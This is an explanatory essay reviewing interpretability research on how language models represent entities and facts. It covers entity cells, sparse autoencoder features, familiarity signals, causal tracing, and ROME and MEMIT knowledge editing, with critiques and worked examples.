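Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", single neurons that respond to one familiar person. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for something similar in seven language models with roughly seven or eight billion weights each. Its "entity cells" are neurons in the MLP layers. An MLP layer turns its input into a longer list of numbers, then returns it to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, which responds to some pattern in the input and, when active, adds a fixed direction to the layer's output.

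They took 200 popular entities from PopQA, the question set based on Wikidata, and placed each name in phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded the activation $a_{\ell j}$ of every neuron $j$ in every layer $\ell$. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they converted each activation into a standardised value $z_{\ell j}$, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the neuron's average. They calculated each neuron's average and standard deviation from 399 prompts on general topics.

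They then gave each neuron a stability score, computed over the prompts $x_i$ about one entity:

$$S_{\ell j} = \frac{\left(\mathrm{mean}_i\, z_{\ell j}(x_i)\right)^2}{\mathrm{std}_i\, z_{\ell j}(x_i) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate cell for that entity. A good candidate is unusually active whenever the name appears, and its activation changes little with the rest of the phrase.

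In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in one of the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that the model identifies entities early. However, the score may favour early layers because it is higher when activations vary less between prompts. In those layers, the activations at "Trump" contain little information from the rest of the phrase, so they hardly vary. A neuron that averages 10 and varies by 0.5 scores 200, while one that averages only 3 but varies by 0.01 scores 900. Yona and colleagues also report using only two prompts per entity, so very small variations can easily occur by chance.

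### Suppressing and activating the cells

A stable neuron might have no effect on the answers, so Yona and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses these neurons. They multiplied a neuron's activation by a factor lowered in steps from 1 to −3. With a factor of −3 on Barack Obama's neuron, a measure of how well the model recalled facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, suppressing the neuron substantially reduced recall of the matching entity without disrupting the model in general.

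Yona and colleagues conclude that these neurons are necessary for the model to recall the facts. But a factor of −3 does more than switch a neuron off, because it reverses the neuron's output and triples its size. The result shows that later layers respond strongly to that output. A factor of 0 would better test whether the model can recall the facts without the neuron.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to recover facts about an entity without using its name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the activations at "X" to an average over many entities. They then activated the neuron for one entity and checked whether the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. They started with two questions for each of the 131 entities that had passed the first test, and kept the 109 questions that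 the model could answer when given the real name.

The model passed 63.3% of these questions with the right neuron, 1.8% with only the average activations, and 1.8% with another entity's neuron. One neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 entities with at least one such question, and using several raised this only to 42. These results are impressive for a change to a single number, but Yona and colleagues chose the strength of the change separately for each entity, from 1 to 200 times the neuron's usual departure from average. They acknowledge that this may make the results look better than a fixed strength would.

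If a model has a concept of an entity, the same neuron should restore answers to many different questions about that entity. The experiment provides little evidence on this, because its 109 questions cover 79 entities, only 30 of which have two questions. The results also pool all the questions, so they don't show how often one neuron restored both of an entity's answers.

### Whether the cells track entities or words

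Yona and colleagues argue that the cells track entities because the same neuron ranks first for different names of an entity. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. The FBI result is the most convincing, since the acronym and the full name look nothing alike. But these are only three entities, all very famous, and two of the tests involve variants or translations of a single name.

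Some results in their list of all 200 neurons count against this interpretation. The city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share neuron 10473 in layer 2. The ancient city of Troy shares a neuron with Helen of Troy, and Japan shares one with the Empire of Japan. In each pair, both names end in the same word, and the method reads the neurons at the last token of the name. The simplest explanation is that these neurons respond to the words "Madrid", "Troy" and "Japan".

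Mexico and New Mexico complicate this explanation because they also end in the same word but have different neurons in different layers. So at least some of these neurons depend on earlier words in the name as well as the last one. Perhaps the model has learned to treat "New Mexico" as a unit, as Feucht and colleagues suggest for "Star Wars", but handles "Atlético de Madrid" partly through "Madrid". The model could still distinguish the club from the city if the club's representation also includes other neurons that respond to "Atlético".

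The suppression and activation tests don't settle whether a neuron stands for an entity or for its name. The neuron for Madrid and Atlético passed the suppression test for both. Even passing the activation test would be ambiguous, because the question supplies part of the answer. If a neuron that stands for the word "Madrid" is active, the model might answer "Spain" when asked which country X is in and "football" when asked which sport X plays. Both answers would be right, one for the city and one for the club. Yona and colleagues used other entities as controls, such as Trump for Obama. Entities that share a name would be more demanding controls, because suppressing a true entity cell for the club should not change the model's answers about the city.

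Universities would provide many such cases, but none of the 200 entities is a university. The University of Miami and the city of Miami might share a neuron for the same reason as Atlético and Madrid. "Cornell University" poses the opposite problem, because it shares its last word with thousands of other institutions. To single out Cornell at that word, a neuron would have to respond to "University" only when it follows "Cornell". A neuron that did this, and ideally also responded to "the Ivy League university in Ithaca", would be much better evidence of an entity cell than one that responds to "Obama".

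The effects were weaker in other models, though instruction training, which turns a base model into a chatbot, made little difference. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the suppression test. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy, so Yona and colleagues also reported a cleaner one between London and Paris. Models from other developers did worse. To pass the activation test in the table below, the matching neurons had to bring the answer's probability to at least 30% of its value with the real name and do clearly better than both controls.

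| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Entities that then passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In the four models from other developers, only 30% to 50% of the alternative names led to the same neuron. In OLMo-7B, suppressing a neuron also affected the control entity. These results are evidence against single entity cells as a general feature of language models. They're weaker evidence against entity representations, because a model could spread its representation of Cornell over hundreds of neurons, and a method that ranks neurons one at a time would miss it.

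### Features spread over many neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Feucht and colleagues cite earlier research that found neurons in the Pythia models responding to phrases as different as "apple developer", "Bloomington" and "research.gate". Many researchers therefore look for features, which can involve many neurons at once. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained separately on a model's activations. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $a(x)$ and then tries to rebuild the vector from that list:

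$$a(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = a(x)W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

JumpReLU sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$, the offsets $b$ and the thresholds $\theta$ to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a(x)\|_0$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding $x$. The second is the number of nonzero entries, weighted by $\lambda$. The autoencoder therefore has to represent each vector as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Each direction is a feature, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. They can also add the direction to the model's activations, which is called steering.

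In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used such an autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the feature was active for phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", for mentions in various languages and for pictures of the bridge. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks would also have been active in these cases, so Templeton and colleagues checked what else activated this one. Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks sometimes activated it weakly, but only the Golden Gate Bridge activated it strongly. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

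Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, labels one feature from Llama-3.1-8B "references to Harvard and Stanford universities". If the label is right, the feature responds to two entities and can't distinguish them. It might help the model recognise a prestigious American university, but to put Harvard in Massachusetts and Stanford in California, the model would need something else that differs between the two.

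The label is doubtful because a language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote it and readers can't check it. The catalogue entry lists no texts that activate the feature. It does list the tokens that the feature makes more likely, including " University", ".edu", "-educated" and the words for university in Chinese, Korean and Turkish. All are natural continuations of "Harvard" or "Stanford", as in "Harvard University", "stanford.edu" and "Harvard-educated". The feature may therefore mainly help predict the next token after any university's name.

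To establish that a feature is specific to Cornell, researchers would need to show, beyond giving it a plausible label, that it responds to Cornell under many descriptions and much less to Harvard, Cornell College and Ithaca. The comparison with Ithaca matters because texts about Cornell often mention the city. Failing to find such a feature wouldn't prove that the model has no representation of Cornell. The Llama autoencoder has 32,768 features to cover everything the model might read about, which leaves few for individual universities. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet found millions of features.

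Steering made Claude talk about the bridge in conversations on any subject. It would be more revealing to hold the feature at zero and ask where the bridge is, when it opened and what colour it is. If the answers depend on the feature, several should get worse together. The model might still answer correctly without the feature, but if it got many facts wrong about this bridge and no other, that would be strong evidence for the entity-concept account.

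### Signals that a name is familiar

Some features respond to whether the model knows an entity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features that, for all four types, were active at the end of known names and inactive at the end of unknown ones, or the reverse.

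Ferrando and colleagues found some features that were active for names the models knew and others that were active for unknown names. One feature was active for LeBron James, San Francisco, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for the invented player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The clearest features were in the middle layers. As a check, they used 283 songs released after the models' training text ended. The features for unknown names were active more often for these songs, as expected.

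These features affect whether a model answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. It declined some and invented answers to others. When they strengthened the feature for unknown names, the model declined almost all of the questions, and it also declined one about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in that feature's direction, it declined far less often. Strengthening the feature for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

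Ferrando and colleagues also found a likely reason in certain attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, which move an entity's attributes from its name to the end of the prompt. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the feature for unknown names reduced their attention to the name, even when the entity was well known. The feature may therefore block recall of facts as well as encourage refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have a related mechanism, in which the model declines to answer by default and features for known entities suppress that refusal.

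Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the models may have a form of self-knowledge about what they can recall. However, steering had only a small effect on the models' answers about their own knowledge. When the smaller Gemma model was asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. A simple signal of familiarity, learned from how often names occur in the training text, could explain most of the results.

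Such a signal is much less than a concept of an entity. The same feature is active for LeBron James and San Francisco, so it can't distinguish them, let alone supply a birthplace or a population. It also doesn't track identity across names. The misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the feature for unknown names, although most people would realise who was meant. But in Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings of "Barack Obama" still led to the usual neuron. These results come from different models and different tests, but a single model could plausibly treat a misspelled name as unfamiliar and still connect it to the right person.

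Knowing an entity doesn't mean knowing every fact about it. In a separate experiment on an earlier Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that predicted, just before the model answered, whether the answer would be right. The best one had an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. It was also active in news stories about undisclosed facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

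A signal of familiarity could cause errors about less famous universities. "Cornell College" contains a very familiar name, so a model might treat the college as known when it has learned almost nothing about it. If that signal suppressed a refusal to give the college's founding year, the model could easily answer 1865, the year Cornell University was founded.

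## Locating a fact and rewriting it

If a model stores Cornell's location in particular weights, researchers should be able to find those weights and change them so that the model gives Chicago as the answer. They have made thousands of such edits since 2022. The edited models usually give the new answer, but researchers disagree about whether this shows where the old fact was stored, or whether it was stored in one place.

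### Causal tracing

Causal tracing looks for the activations that carry a fact while a model is answering. Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it in 2022. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should lead to "Seattle". The method runs the model three times:

1. Clean run: the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations at every token and layer.
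2. Corrupted run: they add random noise to the starting vectors of the name's tokens. The noise is large enough (three times the usual spread of those vectors) that the model loses track of which landmark the prompt names and will probably get the answer wrong.
3. Corrupted run with one activation restored: they repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer they put back the activation from the clean run. The later layers continue from there.

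If $P(o)$, $P_*(o)$ and $P_{*,i,\ell}(o)$ are the probabilities of the right answer $o$ in the three runs, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the activation at token $i$ and layer $\ell$ are

$$\text{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \text{IE}_{i,\ell} = P_{*,i,\ell}(o) - P_*(o)$$

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of which activations can bring the answer back.

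Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 true statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at the last token of the name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. At the name, MLP layers accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6.

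They repeated the third run with the MLP layers at that token frozen in their corrupted state, to test whether the middle MLP layers contribute to the answer. Restoring an activation in the lowest layers now did little to recover the answer, while restoring one in the higher layers still worked. The activations in the lowest layers therefore need processing by later MLP layers before they help with the answer. Freezing attention instead did not have this effect.

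From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve the subject's properties and attention copies them to the end of the prompt, a division of work like the one Geva and colleagues later described. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a fact equally well.

Newer models show a broadly similar pattern. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in hidden words instead of writing strictly from left to right, and finds the same two sites in all four models it tests. *Moir* (2026) compares three model families and finds that the important MLP layers are most concentrated in Qwen3, come earliest in Llama 3.1 and are most spread out in OLMo2.

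Causal tracing corrupts only the name, so it can't easily distinguish the place where a model retrieves a fact from the place where it works out which entity the name refers to. Tracing a prompt about the Space Needle's architect might well lead to the same site. That would be consistent with either a shared representation of the Space Needle or a place where unconnected facts collect. A map averaged over examples can also show a peak that most of those examples lack, as Saynova and colleagues found.

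### Rewriting a value

Meng and colleagues tested their proposal by changing a model's weights. Their method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats an MLP layer as a store of keys and values. The key $k$ is the longer list of numbers that the layer computes from its input. The layer then multiplies the key by a matrix $W$, and the result, $Wk$, is the value that it adds to the token's vector. To move Cornell to Chicago, ROME would take three steps:

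1. Find the key. Give the model the words "Cornell University" after each of 50 short random texts, record the key at the last token of the name in one chosen layer, and take the average, $k_*$.
2. Find the new value. Search for a vector $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Chicago" if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Cornell University is a", so that Cornell remains a university.
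3. Change the matrix so that $k_*$ leads to $v_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

$W$ is the old matrix and $\hat{W}$ the new one. $Wk_*$ is the old value for Cornell, so $v_* - Wk_*$ is the change the edit must make. $C = KK^{\top}$, where the columns of $K$ are keys that the layer computes for a sample of Wikipedia text, and $C^{-1}$ is its inverse. The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. The top of the fraction is a column times a row, which gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. The bottom is a single number that ensures $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. $\hat{W}$ changes the values of the sampled keys less than any other matrix that satisfies this condition, measured by the sum of squared changes.

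### A worked example

Suppose that keys and values contain only two numbers each. The first number in a value pushes the model towards "Ithaca" and the second towards "Chicago". Cornell University has the key $(1, 0)$, and Ithaca College, which is in the same city, has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. The layer's matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both institutions have the value $(5, 0)$, so the model places both in Ithaca. To move Cornell to Chicago, we want its value to be $v_* = (0, 5)$, which is a change of $(-5, 5)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, meaning that the sampled keys favour no direction, the formula gives

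$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -5 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2.5 \\ 5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Cornell's key now produces $(0, 5)$, as intended. Ithaca College's key produces $(2, 3)$, a change of $(-3, 3)$. This is 0.6 of the change to Cornell because the component of Ithaca College's key along Cornell's is 0.6. The output for Ithaca College is now nearer to Chicago than to its old value, although nobody edited that entity's fact. An entity with the key $(0, 1)$, which has no component along Cornell's, would keep its old value.

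The matrix $C$ is meant to limit such damage. If $C$ were computed from only these two keys, $C^{-1}k_*$ would be $(1, -0.75)$, and Ithaca College's share of the change would be $0.6 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0$. A real layer handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so the edit can't leave the outputs for all the other keys unchanged.

The edit spreads according to how similar the keys are, whether or not the names refer to the same entity. If an edit changes the location of "Cornell University" from Ithaca to Chicago, the model may still place "Cornell" in Ithaca when the two names produce very different keys. It may also place "Cornell College" in Chicago when that name's key is close to the key for "Cornell University".

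A very small denominator in the formula can also cause problems by making the change enormous. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting edits, which was used to change China's location to Antarctica in GPT-2 XL. That one edit multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by about 50. The problem arises when the name is a single token at the start of the prompt, and a corrected version of ROME avoids it.

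### How well the edits work

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to test edits that insert false statements. For each edit, they checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and whether it still did when they reworded the prompt. They also tested the model on "neighbours", other subjects for which the old answer is true. If an edit moves Cornell out of Ithaca, for example, Ithaca College is a neighbour. The figures are for GPT-2 XL.

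| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it for other wordings | Keeps the old answer for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After a ROME edit, the model gives the new answer to other wordings too, and its answers about the neighbours stay nearly the same. In the larger GPT-J, only 10.3% of answers about neighbours were correct after further training, compared with 78.9% after ROME. Edits worked best at the last token of the name and in the middle layers, which Meng and colleagues took as confirming their tracing results.

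These scores don't test whether the edit still applies when the entity is called by another name, because the reworded prompts in CounterFact always use the exact same name. A model could score 100% even if the edit changed what it associates with "Cornell University" but not with "Cornell".

Later methods build on ROME. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which can make thousands of edits at once by spreading each change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). *AlphaEdit* (2024) limits each change to directions that the keys of other facts don't use, so the values for those facts should stay the same.

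### Whether an edit reveals where the fact was

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether changing a fact by editing a layer shows that the fact was in that layer. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. In one example, the edit moves the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer, measured as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

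If tracing finds where a fact is, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, such as in layers 16 to 20, but edits to the usual layers still worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

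Those last two percentages are less decisive than they look, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failures in the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as making the model less likely to say "Spain", or more likely to say it when noise corrupts the university's name. Although the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average in these experiments, tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

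Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. But it also means that a successful edit at layer 6 shows only that the layer can store the new fact. The original may have been stored in a different layer.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an edit could work in a layer that never held the fact. Some directions in an MLP layer's key have no effect, because the matrix $W$ turns them into zero. One of these "disconnected" directions may still differ between two prompts, say one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. There may also be a "dormant" direction, which could change the answer but normally doesn't vary. Now suppose that researchers intervene along the direction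 halfway between them:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\mathbf{v}_{\text{disconnected}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

If the two prompts differ by an amount $d$ along the disconnected direction, copying the component along $\mathbf{v}$ from one prompt to the other adds $d/2$ along each of the two directions. The change along the disconnected direction has no effect on the answer, but the change along the dormant one can alter it. $\mathbf{v}$ then appears to represent the landmark's location, though the model never used it for that purpose. Makelov and colleagues show that interventions like this are approximately equivalent to rank-one edits, so ROME can create a new pathway to an answer instead of overwriting the old one.

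Benz and colleagues report an edit that looks like such a new route. Before they edited GPT-2 XL, the first sign of Elon Musk's birthplace appeared in layer 39, and "South" (for South Africa) became the most likely next token three layers later. They then used ROME on layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, and "Germany" was the most likely token from layer 24. They would expect the new country to appear at about the same depth as the old one if the edit had simply replaced it. This is only one fact, though, and ROME searches for a value that makes the new answer as likely as possible. Such a value might make the answer appear early even if ROME had written it where the old fact was.

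Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same weakness in a different setting. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, an older chat model, and made its answers more truthful by intervening there. Their kind of intervention worked much better on those heads than on random ones. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best change at each location, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training the whole model for truthfulness. Of 24 heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own. A general tendency such as truthfulness may be easier to induce from many places than a single fact such as a university's location. Still, anyone who claims that an edit has located a fact should check whether the best edit elsewhere works as well.

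### Knowledge neurons

Other researchers have looked for facts in single neurons. In 2022, Dai and colleagues argued that a fact depends on a handful of "knowledge neurons" in the MLP layers of BERT. They gave each neuron a score for its contribution to the answer:

$$\alpha = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\gamma$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's actual activation, and $P(\gamma\bar{w})$ is the probability of the right answer when researchers scale that activation by $\gamma$. If everything else stays fixed, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is how much the probability would fall if they set the activation to zero.

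Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the same method to look for neurons linked to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". These neurons were in the same upper layers as the ones for facts and seemed about as localised. However, the small number of neurons is partly due to the procedure, which adjusts its threshold until two to five remain.

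Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It did the same to "scattered", which isn't plural but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons follow patterns in how words occur together, and that MLP layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. They also object that changing the neurons rarely changes the answer. At most 5.2% of answers flipped in the grammar tests, and Yao and colleagues had found success rates between 1.7% and 47.9% for facts, depending on the model and dataset.

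The result for "scattered" supports the word-association account of that neuron. The argument from grammar is less persuasive. A method that finds neurons for grammar as easily as for facts isn't specific to facts, but the neurons it finds for a fact may still help the model recall it. The low success rates also don't apply to ROME, whose edits nearly always produce the new answer. Niu and colleagues' main complaint about ROME is that the new answer often fails to carry over to related questions.

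### One fact, several wordings

If a fact has a fixed location, different wordings of the same question should lead to it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this by finding the knowledge neurons for each wording separately and calculating a consistency score:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for at least two wordings}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

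Suppose three ways of asking where Cornell is lead to four neurons each, and the only overlap is one neuron that two of the wordings share. There are 11 different neurons, so the score is 1/11, or about 0.09.

In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts were classified as inconsistent under all three methods for finding the neurons. The figure was 55% for LLaMA2-7B and 42% for GPT-2. These percentages depend on where Chen and colleagues set the threshold, but the scores themselves are low. In LLaMA3-8B, the inconsistent facts averaged 0.03 and the "consistent" ones only 0.16 to 0.19, so even a "consistent" fact had few neurons in common across its wordings.

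Chen and colleagues then tried to erase facts from LLaMA3-8B by setting the weights of the neurons for one wording to zero. They scored how well the erasure carried over to other wordings, and got 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it doubled the model's perplexity and damaged its answers to unrelated questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons belong to the question instead of the fact, and that attention selects which ones to use.

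Causal tracing is also sensitive to wording. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's city in GPT-2 XL with three prompts:

| Prompt | Layer |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

*KnowledgeDebugger* presents a tool, so these examples are illustrations rather than a systematic experiment. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds something similar for general rules. Tracing a rule from its formula or description led to earlier layers than tracing it from a particular case.

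These results count against a single fixed location for each fact, but they don't show that the model lacks a single representation of the Eiffel Tower. The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", and later words can't affect the activations at earlier ones in these models, so the activations at the end of the name are identical in both. The difference between layers 16 and 20 must come from how the model uses those activations when it processes the rest of the prompt, or from the random noise. Similarly, the neurons Chen and colleagues identified might handle the wording of a question after the model has identified the entity.

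### Comparing a model before and after an edit

Defenders of localisation can point out that the disagreement is mostly about single layers and neurons. Benz and colleagues found that different wordings tended to lead to the same region of the model, even if not to the same layer. The study of masked diffusion models also checked its tracing results with two other methods, one of which disables MLP layers, and both pointed to the end of the name. Hase and colleagues themselves think tracing gives real information about where a model carries a fact during processing, but they consider that a different question from where best to intervene.

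Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, try to use edits without assuming that the edited layer held the fact. They apply MEMIT to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and look at which features change. They find the features with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder replaces the MLP layers and shows how much each feature contributes to an answer.

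When Friedman and Song edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, the features that disappeared included one that responds to "Grand Palais at Paris" and another for the French Revolution. The features that appeared included one for "in Rome, Italy" and others for Roman antiquity, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy. So the edit changed more than the link to a single word. Friedman and Song also tested whether the features affect the answer by changing groups of them in the unedited model, for up to 24 edits. Activating the top 5% of the features that appeared raised the score of the new answer by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen only for their influence on the answer.

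The method gives less evidence about where the old fact was. The new features at the tower's name were in layers 7 to 10, where MEMIT had written its change, so their location mainly reflects the edit. The features that disappeared were mostly at the end of the prompt in layers 15 to 25, where the model was already preparing to output "Paris". Suppressing them worked about as well as suppressing features chosen for their influence, or somewhat worse when the researchers suppressed only the features that changed most. The transcoder was also trained on the unedited model, so it fits the edited one less well.

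The features Friedman and Song describe are about Paris and Rome. They show that the answer "Rome" brings other ideas about Rome with it, but not that the model has a single representation of the Eiffel Tower that it also uses to answer questions about the tower's height or builder.

### The entity side and the relation side

A fact such as (Cornell University, located in, Ithaca) has an entity side and a relation side. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) reasoned that editing either side should have the same effect, because both belong to the same fact. They edited facts from each side and tested each edit from both sides. The table gives the percentage of ROME edits that produced the intended answer.

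| Model | Side edited | Success on the entity side | Success on the relation side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Entity | 99.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Relation | 27.9 | 100.0 |
| GPT-J | Entity | 100.0 | 91.4 |
| GPT-J | Relation | 31.0 | 100.0 |

Edits to the entity side mostly carried over to the relation side, although less reliably when Wei and colleagues reworded the prompts (about 74% in both models). Edits to the relation side mostly failed to carry over to the entity side. They also ran causal tracing with noise on the relation words instead of the name, which pointed to higher MLP layers and to attention in the middle and upper layers. They conclude that models represent entities and relations separately rather than storing a fact as one unit.

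The two sides are equivalent in the notation, but they needn't be equivalent in a model. The words "is located in" occur with every university, so an edit tied to them isn't specific to Cornell. Wei and colleagues didn't measure whether unrelated facts changed, so an edit from the relation side might also have changed the model's answers about where many other places are.

We would expect this separation if the model first forms a representation of Cornell and then uses the words for the relation to pick out the city or the founding year. But a model with separately stored facts could also process the name and the relation in different places, so the result is mainly evidence against the idea that each fact has its own self-contained slot.

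### What a location would show about a concept

If researchers found the exact weights that make a model say Cornell is in Ithaca, they would know the cause of only that answer. Cornell's founding year could come from the same layer without being connected to its location, just as unconnected facts can appear in the same activations.

ROME's picture of an MLP layer partly fits the entity-concept account. ROME computes the key from the name before the model has processed any question, so every question that starts with "Cornell University" would use the same key and the same value. That value would have to carry everything the layer contributes about Cornell, which is why the search for a new value has to include a penalty that keeps the model treating Cornell as a university. But because the key depends on the name, "Cornell" and "the university that Ezra Cornell co-founded" may have different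 keys and values. If so, the model would have a separate set of facts for each name or description and nothing that represents the university itself.

A concept also doesn't need a single location. MEMIT's edits work although they are spread over several layers, and Hochman and colleagues found second sets of layers, which suggests that unedited models don't keep each fact in one place either. Entity cells like those Yona and colleagues looked for would make a concept easy to find, but a model could meet the requirement of causal use with neurons scattered over many layers.

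## What follows, and fails to follow, from an edited fact

An edit can tell us about a model's concepts even if it doesn't reveal where the old fact was stored. Suppose researchers edit a model so that it places Cornell University in Chicago. If the model uses one representation of Cornell to answer many questions, the edit should also change some of its other answers and leave the rest as they were.

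### Moving Cornell to Chicago

| Question about Cornell | Before the edit | If Cornell is in Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Which state is it in? | New York | Illinois |
| Which time zone is it in? | Eastern | Central |
| What is the nearest airport? | Ithaca's | Midway or O'Hare |
| Who founded it? | Ezra Cornell and Andrew Dickson White | No change |
| When did they found it? | 1865 | No change |
| Where was the farm that Ezra Cornell gave as its site? | Ithaca | Unclear |
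| Which state's land-grant university is it? | New York's | Unclear |

The last two answers are unclear because the edit gives only a location. If Cornell moved to Chicago, it still started on a farm in Ithaca. If it has always been in Chicago, either the farm was there too or Ezra Cornell gave some other site. A person told only that Cornell is in Chicago couldn't know which of these happened, so a fair test should accept answers that fit any of them.

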